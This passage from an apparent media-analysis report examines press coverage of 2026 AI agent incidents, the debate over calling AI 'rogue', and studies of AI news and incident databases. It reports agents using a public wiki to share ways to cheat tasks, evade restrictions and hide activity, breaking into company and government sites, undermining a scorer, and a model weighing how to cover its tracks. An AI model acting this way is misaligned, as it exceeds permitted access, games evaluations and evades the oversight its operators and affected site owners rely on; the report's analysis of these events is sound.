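Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. The suspicion makes little sense for this incident, because AISI doesn't sell models and its report mostly embarrasses AISI itself.

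### The German wiki

Outsiders found the next case, which OpenAI had not announced. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

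The agents were working on timed research tasks in an environment meant to let them read the web but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The wiki's old software accepts an edit from anyone who opens a suitably worded web address, so the agents could edit it with only permission to read.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reported that agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

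A moderator outside OpenAI saw the agents' work nine days after it began but had no particular reason to suspect AI, and the pages stayed on the open web all summer. A group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered them in late August while looking for stray agents. The group had asked another AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website could be edited in this way, and its answers included old wikis.

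The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI because about half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. The names are weak evidence, since anyone can pick a name, and many other companies use Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI settled the question within days by confirming the link, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported.

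It is less certain what OpenAI knew and when. Two unnamed people told Reuters that officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet. Four said that investigators who wanted to look further had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in that report. In explaining the omission this way, OpenAI did not deny that officials had known about the wiki.

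Willison could not see why OpenAI would cover up something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But nobody recognised that evidence for three months, and nobody was asking about it, so OpenAI didn't need to hide anything to keep the story out of the news. Staying silent might have worked for much longer. Reuters' sources also described something milder than a cover-up.

The word "hijacked" in Reuters' headline is strong for a site that invites public edits, although the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered these a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. Independent investigators soon found more than ten other sites that the agents had used, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. This time Reuters wrote, in *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026),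 that the behaviour "did not amount to hacking" and was in some respects closer to spam. By then the word "hijacked" had spread, and in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the agents of "hijacking public websites to coordinate rogue operations".

The OECD's automated monitor gave the wrong year for the German wiki incident in two summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Perhaps the model that wrote the summaries converted a phrase like "this spring" into the wrong date. Anyone who counts incidents by these dates will find one in 2023 and another in 2024, instead of a single incident in 2026.

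### Government websites in Australia and the United States

The press learned of the next incident from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York, he said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened some non-public files. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, though the investigation was continuing.

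Some coverage made the breach sound much worse than it was. The SBS News headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) named the whole scheme, where "Medicare statistics site" would have been accurate. The summary of Hall's *Scientific American* article, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, says that the agent "secretly accessed Australian government health care records", which most readers will take to mean patients' files. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), in the cybersecurity publication The Record, said that the portal contained "private information" but made clear that the agents had not opened anyone's medical records.

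Smalley and Greig give a more useful account of the delay. OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, while reviewing its tests after the Hugging Face incident, and notified Medicare on 10 September. Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it "should have handled our response better".

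OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later, though there is a case for checking the facts before alarming a government. After OpenAI's email, the public waited another 13 days to learn of the incident. Officials may have needed that time to find the message and begin their own investigation, but OpenAI was not the only party that knew.

On 1 October The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) described a study by Asymmetric Security, a security firm. "Covered up tracks" implies intent, but the photo caption says the firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

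The American case was milder. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and public Census Bureau data. *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department* (Mark, 2026) credits The New York Times with reporting the American incidents first. The research lab Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had also tried a crude hack on an Education Department site and failed. Transluce's full report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar failed attempt on Canada's national archives. The researchers found no case in their data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

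Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026), overstated what happened, because downloading public pages is not infiltration. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), understated it with a headline that could describe a routine search for public information, although the article includes the attempted hack.

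### Why nobody had to tell the public

In two of the five cases, the best evidence was on servers that only the developer or tester could search. But a company that runs more than a hundred thousand tests will miss a handful of break-ins in its logs unless it has software to detect them, and neither Anthropic nor AISI had adequate monitoring of this kind.

The law did little to shorten the delays, because data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach. When an AI company's agents break in, the company is the intruder, and the organisation that must report may not know about the breach. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected its intrusion.

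Rules for AI developers have a different gap. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web pointed out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. California's law, as passed in 2025, mostly requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, and journalists cannot obtain those reports.

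Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the wiki affair proved that disclosure should be mandatory. By 25 September, OpenAI had introduced the disclosure framework it had promised and published six reports of unexpected behaviour. That is an improvement, but the framework is voluntary, so the company decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI had already judged a fourth Australian case too minor to disclose because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". That judgement may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check it until they knew the case existed.

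### Panic or neglect?

Critics faulted the coverage for opposite reasons. In September, technology writer Karl Bode accused the press of spreading a doomsday panic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused journalists of neglecting the danger of AI, and a columnist who had not written about that danger made the same complaint.

Bode has a point about the headlines. "Broke out of its cage", "hacked Medicare" and "infiltrated" all overstate the evidence. The known damage from the five cases is mainly stolen credentials, some copied company data, a few non-public government files and a lot of cleanup for one wiki moderator. The timing also made matters look worse. Every event in the table with a known date was over by 28 July, but most of the revelations came in September, so a reader could easily have concluded that agents were still breaking loose every week. By then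 OpenAI said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments involved in the Australian breaches.

"Panic" is still too strong a word for most of the reporting. The articles under the worst headlines were generally more careful than the headlines, and some coverage was too mild. The incidents did limited damage but were a legitimate reason for concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each run agents that attacked strangers' systems, and the companies took weeks or months to find out.

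Soares's charge is harder to test. The wiki pages were public from May, and Transluce worked from public web archives, so a newsroom with a technically skilled reporter could have found either story, but none did before the researchers. No journalist could have read Anthropic's transcripts, though, and the claim that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks came out only through Reuters' inside sources. Soares's concerns also go well beyond stray agents. He has argued for years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and five incidents can't show whether the press has given that possibility too little attention. In these cases, the press depended on companies, officials and volunteers to learn what agents had been doing, and it could have done more of the searching itself.

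## The argument over saying that AI "went rogue"

Many headlines about the 2026 incidents said that AI had "gone rogue". Deutsche Welle and NPR used the phrase for the Hugging Face intrusion, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applied it to the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Critics object that the phrase blames software for what people did. Defenders think it accurately conveys an important fact, that developers had lost control of their systems. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "rogue" can mean at least three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

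### The Associated Press reminder

On 23 September 2026, the day Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, the Associated Press Stylebook posted a reminder on X. It opened with "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" and asked journalists to avoid language that gives them human characteristics, according to Futurism's *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* quotes further AP advice to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Neither passage contains the word "rogue".

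Most of this advice was three years old. The AP added a chapter on AI to its stylebook in August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). In the AP's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir says the guidance told journalists not to attribute human characteristics or gendered pronouns to AI, and to remember that people with their own biases and aims build it. Garance Burke, who wrote the chapter, told the Reuters Institute that coverage of AI needed more "journalistic rigour". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that in August 2026 someone on Bluesky asked the AP to go further and ban "hallucinate", calling it an "industry-friendly term".

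The September argument was mostly about the opening sentence, which makes a claim about AI rather than about writing. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought AI systems obviously think and understand, since they can solve Millennium Problems (famous problems in mathematics) on their own.

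All three work for companies that sell AI, but Rozenshtein has a point. Careful reporters avoid writing that a politician "lied" when they know only that a statement was false, and they don't need a style guide to say that politicians do not lie. The AP could have given the same advice about AI without its opening sentence. That sentence also treats four different verbs alike. Ball's example of mathematics is a fair reason to say that a system understands a problem, but not that it feels or wants anything.

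Landymore called the reaction a "meltdown", which is a strong word for a handful of disapproving posts. Darth Sahara (2026) was calmer in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?*, written for the Russian technology site iXBT, and took the AP's advice as a cautious habit of describing what a system observably does. Sahara suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with saying that the system correctly interprets the request. But "interprets" is arguably a mental verb too, so avoiding such verbs is harder than it looks.

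In the Columbia Journalism Review column, published on 22 October, Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Navaroli argues that since nobody would say this child had gone wild or escaped containment, journalists shouldn't say it about software that is good at spotting patterns.

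With one change, the comparison would also support the other side. Nobody had told the child to stay offline. If a parent had cut off the Wi-Fi and the child had used a stranger's room number to get back on, most people would say the child had disobeyed, and some would also blame the parent.

### The people missing from the sentence

The sentence "AI went rogue" makes the AI the subject and mentions no people. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to this kind of sentence in general. They sort anthropomorphic language into groups, including words for thinking, emotion, communication and agency, and suggest replacements. A "goal" becomes a "success condition", and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". Bianet's *"Yapay zeka" hakkında nasıl konuştuğumuz hakkında konuşmamız gerekiyor* (2026), a Turkish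 translation of another of their articles, gives two reasons in its summary for avoiding anthropomorphic language: it oversells the systems, and it encourages a worldview in which nobody holds developers responsible for results that are sometimes deadly.

The Hugging Face intrusion strongly supports this argument. Calling the models "rogue" leaves out the people who reduced the models' refusals, left the monitors off and let the test continue after an alert. Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, said he would "be wary of jumping to 'rogue AI'". He said the models had an objective and an environment that rewarded successful hacking, and they pursued the objective further than their operators expected. He considered that fundamentally different from deciding to rebel.

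Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes Buckley and adds that he thinks executives like the "rogue" story because it makes their products seem powerful and distances them from responsibility. Executives may well benefit, but in July the word "rogue" came from headline writers, not from OpenAI. Bode also writes that the agents left through "an open door", although they had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. He still calls the attack the first fully autonomous AI hack, so he is objecting to how the press covered it.

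Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) takes a similar position. It dismisses “rogue” as an anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait, but the rest of its headline says that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. A writer can therefore reject the word without thinking the incidents are trivial.

Some critics think the language creates much of the fear. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, that human terms can exaggerate the threats people perceive. Weatherby (2026) argues this at more length in The New York Times, in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*. Weatherby accepts harmless cases, such as saying "you" to a chatbot, but traces the panic about out-of-control AI to a misleading way of thinking that starts in AI research and spreads to headlines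 and policy.

Weatherby's example is Anthropic research that compared models to Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who decides to live up to his bad name. The researchers believed that a model which learns to cheat in one area takes on the identity of a wrongdoer and then misbehaves more widely. Weatherby is right to be suspicious of the literary comparison. But researchers can test whether a model trained to cheat on one task breaks more rules on others by counting the violations, and if it does, developers have a problem whether or not the comparison is apt.

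### Responsible but not in control

Casey Newton replied to the critics in late July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which discloses at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton had once seen the value of not describing AI in human terms, because people build these systems and talking about a model's intentions can excuse those people. But he argues that a lab can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the Hugging Face attack showed both the responsibility and the lack of full control.

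These two claims don't conflict. Owners are responsible for their dogs precisely because dogs do things nobody told them to do, and saying "the dog bit a child" doesn't usually excuse the owner. Newton also pointed out that a company under attack will hardly care whether the attacker is sentient. This is true of the company's security team, but the public has other reasons to care how the attack came about.

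Some of the people most particular about words accepted the facts, so Newton went too far in complaining that "AI denialists are obsessed with the definitions of terms". On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the intrusion that described groups of agents as "civilizations" and said that agents "became giddy with excitement". Hurley (2026) traced the argument that followed in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better testing and sandboxes. Sriram Krishnan recommended Patel's account for its timeline but rejected its vocabulary.

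Shevlin also warned that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less clever than they are. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding human language at all costs. Hurley found that a person's employer did not predict their view. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, works at Google DeepMind, as Shevlin does, but wanted safety researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide".

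A strict ban would cause the most trouble with the verb "know". In Anthropic's tests, two models identified their targets as real, and only one of them stopped. A reporter barred from writing "knew", "realised" or "recognised" could easily merge the two cases into "the models accessed real systems", which leaves out the most worrying fact, that one model continued after identifying its target as real. The reporter could instead write that the model's reasoning text identified the target as a real company before the model continued the attack. This follows the AP's rule and is more precise than "knew", but it takes more words, and an editor short of space may cut them.

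Evidence now also comes from a model's internal activity, not just its written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a case in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was using a tool that translates internal activity into readable text, and the translation showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. Scott Alexander took this as proof that a model can know it is breaking the rules and go ahead. The tool may translate imperfectly, but a result like this is hard to report without some word for what the model was representing internally.

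### Three claims in one word

"Rogue" has different meanings even outside AI. A rogue wave is just much bigger than sailors expect, while a rogue trader breaks an employer's rules, often for personal gain. A reader who sees "rogue AI" may take it to mean that the system acted outside its instructions, chose its own final goal, or has a mind.

There is strong evidence that systems acted outside their instructions. OpenAI wrote in August that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company has an interest in blaming its models, but the outside researchers found the same behaviour in the transcripts. There are other cases besides the Hugging Face one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and in 25 of them the agents both exceeded the task and used some deception. The list leaves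 out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenario.

METR's list can't show how often agents do this. It includes only the most interesting cases from METR's own tests, and 21 of the 44 come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR also says that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. But no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

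Reporters still need to check this claim for each incident. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that people use “rogue” for actions that were unexpected but not restricted. That fits parts of the UK institute's tests, where the testers had allowed internet access, but not the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents had to get around controls. Higgins relies mainly on a post in which Sam Altman mentioned a review of agents' internet access, but a review doesn't show that there were no restrictions.

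The evidence that any system chose its own final goal is much weaker. Nothing people learned from logs or transcripts in 2026 settles whether these systems have experiences. Models learn from human writing, so a model can produce excited sentences whether or not it feels excitement. The question may be important for other reasons, but investigators can establish who attacked Hugging Face, and how, without answering it.

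Safety researchers also use "rogue" as a technical term, with a narrower meaning than in headlines. According to Astral Codex Ten, the policy writer Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and counts the Hugging Face attack as mere misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for that report, which came months before the July attack. A headline summarising its finding as "AI ready to go rogue" would use METR's own word but mislead most readers.

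### Bad means and bad ends

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that across dozens of breaches, humans had set the objective and agents had improvised the means of achieving it. An agent can therefore act outside its instructions without having chosen a new final goal.

Even if OpenAI's models were only doing what they were told, as some people say, that isn't very reassuring. Alexander replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". In a well-known thought experiment that Alexander recalls, someone gives an AI the harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the entire world into paperclips and kills everyone.

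The distinction matters more for prevention. If an agent has an acceptable goal but picks bad means, developers can do a lot with clearer limits, narrower permissions and monitoring. An agent with a harmful goal of its own would have a reason to look for ways around these measures, and to behave well while anyone was watching.

The July evidence doesn't clearly support either side. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the attacking agents wanted to undermine the scorer. Buckley's description, that the models pursued their objective further than expected, is correct only if their assigned goal was to get a high score. In that case, they kept the goal but chose terrible means. If they were instead supposed to exploit a particular flaw so that OpenAI could measure their hacking ability, they had abandoned the goal.

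Some agents helped one another at the expense of their own tasks, although nobody had assigned them that goal. This contradicts the claim that every aim came from the prompt. It doesn't show that the agents had a lasting agenda, because they may have learned to cooperate in training, and Cotra describes agents pressuring each other to make such sacrifices.

Cotra saw little effort to deceive people but was still alarmed. The incident felt to Cotra more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but it shows that someone can worry a great deal about AI agents without believing that they rebelled.

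### One headline, four ways

Alexander's post gives the headline the BBC ran in July. The other three versions in the table are rewrites, each following a different rule.

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| BBC | OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack |
| AP guidance | OpenAI says AI models in its hacking test broke into another company's servers |
| Bender and Inie's method | OpenAI breached another company's servers while testing automated hacking software |
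| Human decisions and unexpected behaviour | OpenAI weakened safeguards for a test, and its AI agents broke out and hacked another company |

The BBC's version is short and tells readers that something happened that OpenAI had not planned, but it leaves out every decision OpenAI made. It also combines OpenAI's word "unprecedented" with "rogue", which OpenAI did not use, and no rule about describing AI in human terms would catch that fault.

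The AP version identifies who built the models and whom they affected, but not that the models unexpectedly exceeded their task. A reader could think that the break-in was part of the test, perhaps with the other company's permission. The headline also omits the weakened safeguards, although an editor could mention them and still follow the AP's advice.

Bender and Inie's method makes responsibility clearest because it presents OpenAI as the one that committed the breach. But nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target, and the company took days to find out what had happened. The headline reads like an accusation of corporate espionage, which is a much more serious error than "rogue". Using their list literally would be worse still. Their current replacement for "AI agent" is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which is too long for a headline and which most readers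 would not understand. Bender and Inie want terms that need no explanation, and they invite better suggestions for this one.

The last version includes both OpenAI's decision and the agents' escape, but it uses six more words than the BBC did. It omits "OpenAI says", so readers can't tell that most of the story relied on the company's account at the time. Mentioning the safeguards next to the escape also suggests that one caused the other. OpenAI's later tests partly support that, but reporters could not have known it in July. An editor limited to ten words might do best to write "OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company" and mention the safeguards in the first sentence of the story.

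### Does the wording change what readers believe?

Critics of "rogue" predict that the word will make readers blame the company less and fear AI more. They may overstate how often journalists use such language. A study in *Technical Communication Quarterly* examined mental verbs used with AI in news writing and found that language that treats AI as human was less frequent and more nuanced than many people might assume, according to Digital Journal. The researchers also warned that counting words is not enough, because the meaning depends on context. For example, "needs" describes a requirement in "the model needs more data" but suggests a desire in "the model needs to be free".

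A count of verbs can't show what readers conclude from them. To test the critics' predictions, researchers would have to give similar groups of people the same article under different headlines, such as the four above, and then ask who was at fault and how dangerous AI agents are. Fault and danger need separate questions because a headline saying that a company's software escaped may make readers both more afraid of the software and angrier with the company. The experiment should also include people who see only the headline, since the article usually names the company and often describes the missing safeguards.

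Senator Blumenthal used the word "rogue" in his September letter but still sent it to OpenAI's chief executive, which is a small counterexample to the prediction about blame.

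## What studies of many articles and incident databases show

Moltbook, the Minab strike and the Hugging Face intrusion were among the biggest AI stories of 2026. Such stories may contain more mistakes than ordinary coverage because many outlets rewrite them in a hurry, or fewer because more people check them. Studies of ordinary coverage, using samples of thousands of articles, show a good deal about the tone and subjects of AI news but little about its accuracy. The databases built from that news introduce further mistakes.

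### Tone in four regions

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Its sample of 12,924 articles, published from January 2022 to September 2024, included 8,924 that were mainly about AI and 4,000 that came up in the same keyword search but were about something else. Two language models summarised the moral of each article in one sentence and then in a few keywords. The researchers classed words such as "risk" and "privacy" as caution, and "progress" and "efficiency" as innovation. Human raters found at least 82 per cent of each model's keywords relevant.

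Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. North American articles about other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8 per cent. The North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were. They concluded that most of the extra caution reflects generally negative reporting in North America rather than special concern about AI.

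That is plausible, but the adjustment for sentiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The sentiment question in the paper's appendix asks how the story portrays AI, and a story that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for sentiment therefore removes some of the concern about AI that the study was trying to measure. If the same question was used for the comparison articles, the models were rating the portrayal of AI in stories that barely mention it. The caution list also includes "safety", "security" and "trust", so a positive story about AI making roads safer could count as cautionary.

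Gloomier coverage isn't necessarily less accurate. One of the two Chinese outlets in the sample is the state-run China Daily, whose optimism about AI may reflect government policy as much as the evidence.

### Which dangers make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI dangers the press covers in six countries. They searched a global news index for 40 AI-related terms and downloaded 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o found descriptions of harm in 12,385 of them, about 40 per cent, and sorted the harms into seven categories. On 300 harms that the researchers had labelled by hand, its sorting scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

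The table gives the three categories with the clearest national differences, as percentages of each country's articles. An article can fall into several categories.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
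| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-wing ones. Many of the right-wing articles were complaints that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected Black applicants and other people of colour, so the higher figure doesn't show that right-wing outlets were more worried about minorities. The right-wing figure is also based on only about 460 articles.

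The category for AI safety failures has a similar problem. It included 20.0 per cent of American articles, but left-wing outlets mostly wrote about unreliable systems with weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets mostly wrote about AI that might exterminate humanity. The total therefore can't show whether the press spreads panic about AI or neglects the danger.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 per cent of the articles they tried to collect, partly because of paywalls. Piper and Pearman's North American sample consisted of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The Globe and Mail, which all charge for access, so the two studies probably describe different parts of the American press. Neither study covers articles published after autumn 2024, so the Air Force drone story is the only one of the cases from 2023 to 2026 that they could have included.

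### Reliance on industry sources

Older research found that companies strongly influenced AI news. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of the British press which found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers included few critical voices and treated AI more as business news than as science. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations" of AI.

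These findings conflict less with Piper and Pearman's than they seem to. Piper and Pearman estimated that even in North America, about two thirds of AI articles were neutral or positive. A reader who remembers only alarming stories, such as those about killer robots, would be overlooking much of the coverage, including many reports of product launches.

The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* reports that media critics and researchers still think company announcements heavily shape AI coverage. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI and Anthropic were the main early sources on their own agents' break-ins. But a company that admits to a break-in is giving evidence against its own interest, at least on the main point, unlike one advertising a new product. Researchers who only count industry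 sources miss this difference. To measure how much coverage depends on companies, they would also have to record what the company wanted readers to believe and whether the reporter could check it.

### How an article becomes a database entry

The OECD's largely automatic monitor and the human-edited AI Incident Database probably draw on many of the same articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

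The OECD's monitor uses a commercial service that collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents or, if the harm is only potential, as hazards. It then classifies each article separately, and the event gets the most common label.

Finally, the software looks for duplicates. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are most similar. Another model then checks whether any of them describe the same event. The OECD's methodology page puts the output at around ten new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

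OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public website, listed about 18,935 entries by November 2026. Many are things most people would not call AI incidents. A forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years counts as a hazard, as do Norway's limits on new data centres. Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes counts as an incident, though the professor recovered the files.

People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, so its totals depend on how they spend their time. It gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) says in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports about Kosovo's election had prompted him to search for older cases there, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the number of articles attached to an incident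 is also a poor guide to how much attention it got. A single prolific contributor often supplies most of an incident's articles, and one such contributor said they stopped when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

### What the counts can show

*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) used the AI Incident Database to trace how journalists' interests changed. The three business students used software to turn each report into numbers, group similar reports and plot them on a map. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018, algorithms with wider social effects such as predictive policing by 2019, and chatbots and deepfakes from 2023. The broad shift is believable because it follows changes in the technology. The map's axes are less reliable because the students named them ("targeted" to "broad" and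 "digital" to "physical") by looking at where the reports had landed. They also asked whether political bias affects coverage, but could not answer this with their method.

They noticed that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 and attributed this to a problem with data collection rather than a fall in incidents. Booth (2026), citing the AI Incident Database, wrote in TIME in January that reports of AI incidents had risen 50 per cent year over year from 2022 to 2024. Unless the database's editors have since filled the gap, that comparison starts from an artificially low year, which exaggerates the increase. Journalists' stories had also become entries in the database, and Booth's article then reported the number of entries as news.

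OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including deepfakes, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes make up a growing share of the reports, some make up a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as its coverage grows. For example, a theme that went from 100 of 1,000 entries to 150 of 3,000 would fall from 10% to 5% of the total. Similarly, the OECD's finding that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news may only mean that AI news as a whole grew faster.

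### Six entries for one strike

The Minab school strike shows how errors get into these records and stay there. In articles of 18 and 26 March, Semafor and The Guardian corrected the claim that AI was to blame, and nobody has since produced evidence that Claude chose the target. The OECD's monitor nevertheless has at least six entries on the strike or its aftermath, all dated 2026:

- 13 March: OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack, which killed over 175 civilians.
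- 18 March: OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes 165 to 180 deaths to an error by a military AI system, "reportedly Claude".
- 14 April: OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) includes the school among the results of Maven's recommendations.
- 2 May: OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) mentions an "AI-enabled target recognition error" and over 160 deaths.
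- 9 June: OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* has Claude "reportedly involved" in the deaths of around 120 children.
- 15 July: OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026) is about the president's suggestion that pictures of the attack were fake.

The 18 March entry shows how the method goes wrong. It had six Italian articles attached, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Only one, an opinion piece, said that Claude had caused the error, but the model put that claim in the title and summary. It classed three articles as hazards, two as background and one as an incident, so the entry became a hazard. The entry therefore reports up to 180 deaths in its summary but states in the explanation below that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The explanation in the 2 May entry is about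 a contract for software to detect underwater mines.

The monitor created the June entry almost three months after the corrections, from new coverage in which Anthropic's chief executive responded to the controversy. The entry counts the strike as an AI incident despite the "uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude noted in its explanation. The OECD's definition requires that the use of AI directly or indirectly led to the harm. The model seems to have applied a much weaker condition, that Claude was in use somewhere in the operation.

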